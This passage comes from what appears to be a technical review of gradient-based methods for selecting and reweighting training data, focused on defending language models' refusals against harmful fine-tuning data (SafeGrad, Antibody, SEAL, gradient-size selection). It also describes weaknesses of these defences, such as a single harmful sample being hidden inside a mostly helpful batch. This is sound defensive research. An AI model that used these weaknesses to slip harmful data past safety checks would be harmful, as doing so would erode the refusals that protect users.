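$T_k$ is the number of tokens in answer $k$, and $p_\theta$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to its token $x_{k,t}$. $A_k$ is the answer's reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation. The ratio corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answers, and works best while those changes are small.

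CROPI scores each problem by comparing its gradient with that of a target set, trains for a while on the top-scoring 10%, then scores all the problems again. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on every problem took 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI. Zhu and colleagues report a 2.16-fold speedup when they include the time spent on scoring but not the time spent generating the stored answers.

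The gain in final accuracy was smaller. After 1,000 steps, the model averaged 70.3% on the target benchmarks with CROPI and 69.4% with all the data. This comparison is slightly too favourable to CROPI because the target sets were sampled from the benchmarks' own test questions. Computing a similar score only once gave 68.7%, so a ranking can become outdated as the model learns.

If the original model answers a problem correctly every time, or never, every $A_k$ is zero and the problem has no gradient. Only about 19,000 of the 47,000 problems had a usable gradient, so this score can't identify a harmful problem among the other 28,000.

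Zhu and colleagues also found a fault in random projection that could affect other gradient methods. They compressed the gradients of 50 problems by ordinary random projection and checked whether each gradient kept its closest neighbours. Only about 13% of the neighbours were kept, barely more than by chance. When they first randomly dropped 90% of each gradient's entries, nearly 80% were kept. They suspect that random projection had amplified rounding errors from 16-bit arithmetic. Anyone using projected gradients can check for this fault by comparing a few of the results with exact dot products.

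### Rewording the target examples

A ranking is hard to trust if it changes when someone rewords the target without changing its meaning. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of each target set with small differences in wording or layout, and used each version to select 5% of the training data. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of samples in both divided by the number in at least one.

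With LESS on Llama 2 7B, the overlap averaged 48.2%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it was only 22.6%, so rewording the instructions replaced more than 60% of the selected samples.

The CIGA method is designed to keep the ranking the same when only the form of the target changes. It uses only one layer, chosen because its gradients are large but vary little between versions of the target. The chosen layers were always near the middle of the network, which agrees with Vitel and Chhabra's results on noisy data. CIGA then combines the gradient ranking with one based on text similarity.

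| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with LESS | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| Overlap with CIGA | 58.3% | 48.7% |
| LESS, gain over random selection | +0.66 | +0.61 |
| CIGA, gain over random selection | +2.11 | +1.04 |
| All data, gain over random selection | +2.48 | −1.12 |

The last three rows are in percentage points, averaged over five benchmarks. CIGA cut the computing time from 74.1 to 21.4 GPU-hours, mainly because it used one checkpoint and LESS used four. Most of the improvement in overlap came from the choice of layer, since the gradient ranking reached 56.4% on Llama without text similarity.

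Even with CIGA, rewording the target set replaces about a quarter of the selected samples on Llama. A developer can reduce the influence of any one wording by averaging scores over several versions of the target set. For safety data, ignoring format entirely could be a mistake, because the list format itself weakened refusals in He and colleagues' experiment.

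## Experiments that weigh samples during training

A filter scores each sample before training, so its scores describe the model only at that point. The alternative is to compare gradients repeatedly during training and adjust each update. The training program can give a conflicting sample less weight, skip it, or remove the part of its gradient that opposes the target.

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) gives a one-weight example that shows how a score computed early in training can be wrong later. The main loss is $(w-10)^2$ and the auxiliary loss is $w^2$. At $w=-20$, a step on either loss raises $w$, so the cosine between their gradients is 1. At $w=5$, the gradients point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. A filter that scored the auxiliary loss only at $w=-20$ would keep it, and training on both losses would then settle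 at $w=5$. Dropping the auxiliary loss once the two conflict lets $w$ reach 10.

Keeping the scores up to date requires computing a target gradient at every step, or at least every few steps, whereas a filter needs only one. Each target gradient is usually noisy because it comes from a small batch. The scores also come from the model being trained, so contaminated data may ruin them, as it did for GradShield.

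### Three earlier methods

Du and colleagues wanted to use an auxiliary task only while it helped the main one. With $g_T$ as the gradient of the main loss and $g_A$ as that of the auxiliary loss, their rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\left[g_T + \max\left(0, \cos(g_T, g_A)\right) g_A\right].$$

They proved that training still converges on the main task if the steps are small enough, though it may take longer. Most of their experiments used a simpler version that adds $g_A$ in full unless the cosine is negative, because a small batch gives a better estimate of the cosine's sign than of its exact value. Even so, in a test with unrelated photo classes, the rule blocked the unhelpful task only after about 15,000 steps.

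Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, applied the idea to single samples, using a small set of correctly labelled images as the target. For each batch, their method imagines a training step in which sample $i$ has weight $\epsilon_i$, and asks how the target loss would respond if that weight rose slightly from zero:

$$u_i = -\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial \epsilon_i}\, L_T\Big(w_t - \eta \sum_j \epsilon_j\, g_j\Big)\right|_{\epsilon=0} = \eta\; g_T \cdot g_i$$

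This is the one-step score from the Taylor derivation. The method then sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to add up to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\max(u_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(u_j, 0)}$$

Three samples with dot products of 3, 1 and −2 would get weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If every dot product in a batch is negative, all the weights are zero and training skips the batch. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

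Ren and colleagues tested the method on two photo collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after corrupting 40% of the labels. They also tried random weights, which leave out about half of each batch. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Wrong labels | Photos | Equal weights | Random weights | Look-ahead weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all classes | CIFAR-10 | 68.0 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
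| Spread over all classes | CIFAR-100 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| All in one class | CIFAR-10 | 59.5 | 69.5 | 86.7 |
| All in one class | CIFAR-100 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 59.3 |

In the first row, random weights produced about 95% of the gain, so a reweighting experiment needs a random-weight control, just as a filtering experiment needs random removal. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights stop the model from fitting the wrong labels too closely. The look-ahead weights did much better when all the wrong labels fell in one class, but some of that gain came simply from having clean images. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning on the same clean images reached 82.8% in the third row.

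The third method, PCGrad, corrects a conflicting gradient instead of shrinking it. When a gradient $g$ has a negative dot product with $g_T$, Yu and colleagues subtract the part that lies along $g_T$:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_T}{\lVert g_T \rVert^2}\; g_T$$

Take the earlier two-weight example, with a target gradient of (2, 1) and a sample gradient of (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1 and the squared length of the target gradient is 5, so

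$$g' = (-1, 1) + \tfrac{1}{5}(2, 1) = (-0.6,\ 1.2).$$

The dot product of $g'$ and (2, 1) is zero, so a step of 0.01 on the corrected gradient leaves the target loss unchanged to first order. The same step on the original gradient would raise it by about 0.01. The sample's own loss falls by 0.018 instead of 0.02, so the correction reduces the progress on the sample by a tenth. In general, the fraction lost is the square of the cosine between the sample's original gradient and the target gradient.

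PCGrad treats all tasks equally and corrects each task's gradient against the others. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. PCGrad also works well only if it makes the corrections in random order, which the paper takes as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. The order doesn't matter when there is only one target to protect.

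Even then, the projection protects the target loss only to first order. In the earlier example with a curved target loss, a step of 0.1 on sample B raised the loss by 0.2575. Projecting B's gradient first reduces the rise to about 0.05, which comes from the curvature. Adam can also reintroduce the conflict, because it rescales each entry after the projection. If past gradients have been four times as large for the second weight as for the first, (−0.6, 1.2) becomes (−0.6, 0.3) up to a common factor, and its dot product with (2, 1) is −0.9.

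### SafeGrad's projection of the user's gradient

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, used projection to protect refusals when a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data. Each training step proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of a batch of the customer's samples.
2. Compute an alignment gradient on a batch of trusted safety examples. The loss measures how far the model's predictions on harmful prompts have moved from those of the original model.
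3. If the two gradients have a negative dot product, project the customer's gradient as above.
4. Add the alignment gradient and update the weights.

They also measured how the cosine between the two gradients depends on the share of harmful samples in the customer's data:

| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

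The steady decline supports using gradient direction to detect harmful data, at least in aggregate. But the angles stay close to 90 degrees, and even when all the data is harmful, projection removes only 2.6% of the gradient's squared length.

For the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on 1,000 samples, mixing film-review classification examples with openly harmful answers. To compute the harmful score, they gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and measured the percentage of its answers that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

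| Defence | 5% harmful data | 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 53.8 |
| SafeInstr (safety examples mixed in) | 3.1 | 37.5 |
| PTST (safety instructions only at test time) | 3.7 | 19.7 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 |

SafeGrad's advantage appears when there is more harmful data. Accuracy on the customer's task averaged 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% without a defence, across five proportions of harmful data. SafeGrad worked about as well on a Llama and a Qwen model, and 20 safety examples were enough.

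These results don't show how much the projection contributes, because SafeGrad also trains on safety examples at every step and there is no control run that adds the same alignment gradient without the projection. The choice of alignment loss did matter. With only ten safety examples and the projection still in use, replacing SafeGrad's alignment loss with the ordinary loss on refusals raised the harmful score from 4.6 to 31.5.

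The small cosines do not rule out that projection could make a real difference either. At a cosine of −0.05, the customer's gradient would cancel the alignment gradient's effect on safety if it were 20 times as long. This is possible early in training, because the alignment loss is at its minimum in the original model, so its gradient starts at zero.

SafeGrad compares gradients for whole batches, so it can miss a harmful sample in a batch of mostly helpful ones. If nine samples each have a dot product of +1 with the alignment gradient and one has −5, their average is positive and the method leaves the batch's gradient unchanged. On clean data the average cosine was slightly positive, so projection may rarely act on harmless-looking samples that weaken refusals. The SafeGrad experiments did not test such samples.

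With this defence, fine-tuning used 3.8 times as much memory-time (gigabytes of GPU memory multiplied by hours) as with no defence. The version with the ordinary refusal loss used about twice as much as with no defence, but its harmful score was 11.7 instead of 4.4 in the same comparison.

### Antibody's sample weights

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, weight single samples without comparing gradients. For each prompt $x$, they ask how probable the training answer $y$ is compared with a standard refusal $y_r$, according to the model's current weights:

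$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The sum runs over the batch. If a harmless sample has $r=3$ and a harmful one has $r=-2$, the harmless sample gets $e^5$, or about 148, times as much weight. The calculation needs no target gradient, so it takes much less computation than SafeGrad. In one test, fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

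The sample weights work only while the model is still more likely to refuse harmful requests than to comply. If harmful samples make refusal less likely, their own weights rise and they do more damage. Antibody therefore prepares the model before any customer data arrives. The first step makes the loss on known harmful answers flat around the model's current parameters, so harmful samples start with small gradients. The second step moves the parameters slightly towards harmful behaviour and trains the model to refuse from there.

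Nguyen and colleagues added these components one at a time. They used Llama 2 7B and 1,000 samples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems.

| Method | Harmful score (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| + flat loss on harmful answers | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| + sample weights | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| + refusal training near harmful weights | 1.2 | 15.1 |

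The sample weights cut the harmful score by about two-thirds but reduced accuracy somewhat. Adding the last component restored most of the lost accuracy. The ablation did not include a run with random weights. With the full method, the harmful score stayed below 1.3% whether 5% or 25% of the samples were harmful. The defence was weaker on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions, where its harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 11.4% for a competing method. It was also weaker at high learning rates. Preparation took 5.8 hours instead of one, though a company needs to do it only once per model.

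Antibody would probably give a high weight to a harmless list or mathematics problem, because the model has no reason to refuse the prompt. Antibody can't recognise this kind of sample, which He and colleagues needed gradients to find. The evidence for both Antibody and SafeGrad comes from openly harmful data.

### SEAL learns a ranking

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for every sample over a whole training run. They set this up as two nested problems, which researchers call bilevel optimisation:

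$$\min_{\omega}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_\omega), \qquad \text{where } \theta_\omega \text{ minimises } \sum_i \alpha_i(\omega)\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

The inner problem trains a model on the customer's data with sample weights $\alpha_i$, which gives the model weights $\theta_\omega$. The outer problem adjusts the parameters $\omega$ that determine the sample weights, so that the trained model also fits a set of safe examples. In principle, this method is closer to the leave-one-out question than a one-step score is, because it evaluates the model at the end of training.

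Finding the best sample weights exactly would take a full training run for every adjustment. SEAL instead trains two models side by side, one on the safe data and the customer's data together, and the other on the customer's data alone. If the first model fits a customer sample worse than the second, the sample probably conflicts with the safe data, so SEAL lowers its weight.

Most of the experiments used a version that saves compute by leaving out the second model. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every sample almost perfectly, so the second model's loss would be close to zero. Each sample's weight then falls in proportion to its loss under the first model. This weighting can't distinguish a sample that conflicts with the safe data from one that is simply hard to learn.

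After learning the weights, Shen and colleagues keep the highest-ranked samples and fine-tune a fresh model on them in the usual way. SEAL learns the ranking while the model is changing, but the ranking stays fixed in the final run. Nguyen and colleagues argue that SEAL suits a company with many one-off customers less well than weights that adapt during fine-tuning, because SEAL must learn a new ranking for each dataset. They did not include SEAL in their experiments.

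The main test used 90,000 ordinary instructions and 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. On harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B had a win rate of 69.3% after training on the 80% of samples that SEAL ranked highest and 56.3% after training on a random 80%. For MerLinite 7B, the rates were 61.5% and 50.0%.

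The advantage depended on how much data SEAL kept. The next table shows the percentage-point gain in MerLinite 7B's win rate on safety tests when a smaller model learned the ranking.

| Data kept | Ranking from Pythia 2.8B | Ranking from Phi-3 Mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.7 | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 14.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 |

Random selection did as well as SEAL when only 20% of the data was kept, presumably because less training left more of the original model's safety intact. Learning the ranking took 14 to 20 hours, about as long as fine-tuning on all the data, which took 16. When all the data was ordinary, SEAL did slightly better than random selection on one safety test and slightly worse on the other. In Hu and colleagues' tests of GradShield, SEAL did no better against openly harmful data than no defence.

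### Selection by gradient size

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use only the length of each sample's gradient, whereas the methods described so far all use safety examples or a standard refusal. This length does not depend on whether the sample pushes the model towards refusals or away from them.

They first ranked about 15,000 ordinary samples from Dolly by gradient length and fine-tuned two models on 3,000 samples from different parts of the ranking. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

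| Training samples | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Longest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Closest to the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The method selects samples during training. In each batch, it discards samples with a loss more than one standard deviation from the mean, computes the gradients of the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as usual.

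Bach and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on four datasets in sequence and averaged attack success over the stages. On Qwen 2.5, the average attack success rate was 36.7% with all the data, 31.1% with random selection and 10.2% with their method. On Llama 3.1, the corresponding rates were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. Choosing the samples with the shortest gradients was even safer on all three models, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

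A method with no safety target can thus prevent much of the damage from ordinary data. Some of the signal that other studies attribute to gradient direction may therefore come from gradient size. A dot product, such as the score behind SafeTulu, can rank a sample with a very long gradient highly even if its direction matches only slightly. He and colleagues normalised their gradients, so length can't have affected their scores directly. Their two-sided ranking is therefore better evidence that direction matters.

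Gradient size may simply reflect answer length. In a sample of 10,000 Dolly texts, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the group with the smallest. Many of the samples with large gradients were classification and short question-answering tasks. Bach and colleagues explain that a chat model tends to give wordy answers, so training it on a terse one requires a large change. Filtering by answer length might work nearly as well and would require no gradients.

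The size of a sample's gradient depends on the model as well as the sample. Nguyen and colleagues found that harmful samples had larger gradients than harmless ones after ordinary safety training, but smaller gradients after Antibody's preparation. In a model prepared that way, choosing samples with small gradients could favour the harmful ones.

### Separating size from direction

Bach and colleagues found that clipping (shrinking any gradient above a set length) lowered attack success only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They argue from this that the problem lies in particular samples and not purely in the size of their gradients. But standard clipping acts on the average gradient of a batch, so it leaves each sample's share of the update unchanged. Adam also cancels most of the effect if clipping shrinks every batch by a similar factor. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the size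 of individual samples' gradients matters.

The paper's evidence on direction is also weak. It compares each sample's gradient with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the original pretrained ones. In the final layer of a Qwen model, the cosine was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. The middle layers showed no effect. By the paper's own definitions, the sign is wrong as well. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive cosine means that they move away from the pretrained model, not back towards it.

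A retraining test could separate the two explanations by varying size and direction independently:

1. Sort a pool of ordinary samples into groups with similar gradient lengths and similar answer lengths.
2. Within each group, rank the samples by their cosine with a two-sided refusal target.
3. Fine-tune separate models on the most and least suspect samples from each group, with the same number of samples and updates.
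4. Repeat the runs with every sample's gradient scaled to the same length before averaging.

If gradient direction matters, the most suspect samples in each group should do more damage than the least suspect ones. If gradient length matters, damage should rise with length at a given cosine, and most of that rise should disappear after the scaling in the fourth step. Any rise that remains would suggest that something else about the long-gradient samples, such as their content or format, contributes to the damage.

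A check that takes less computation is to add a ranking by gradient length alone to any test of an alignment score. Computing the score already requires each sample's gradient, so finding the lengths takes almost no extra work.
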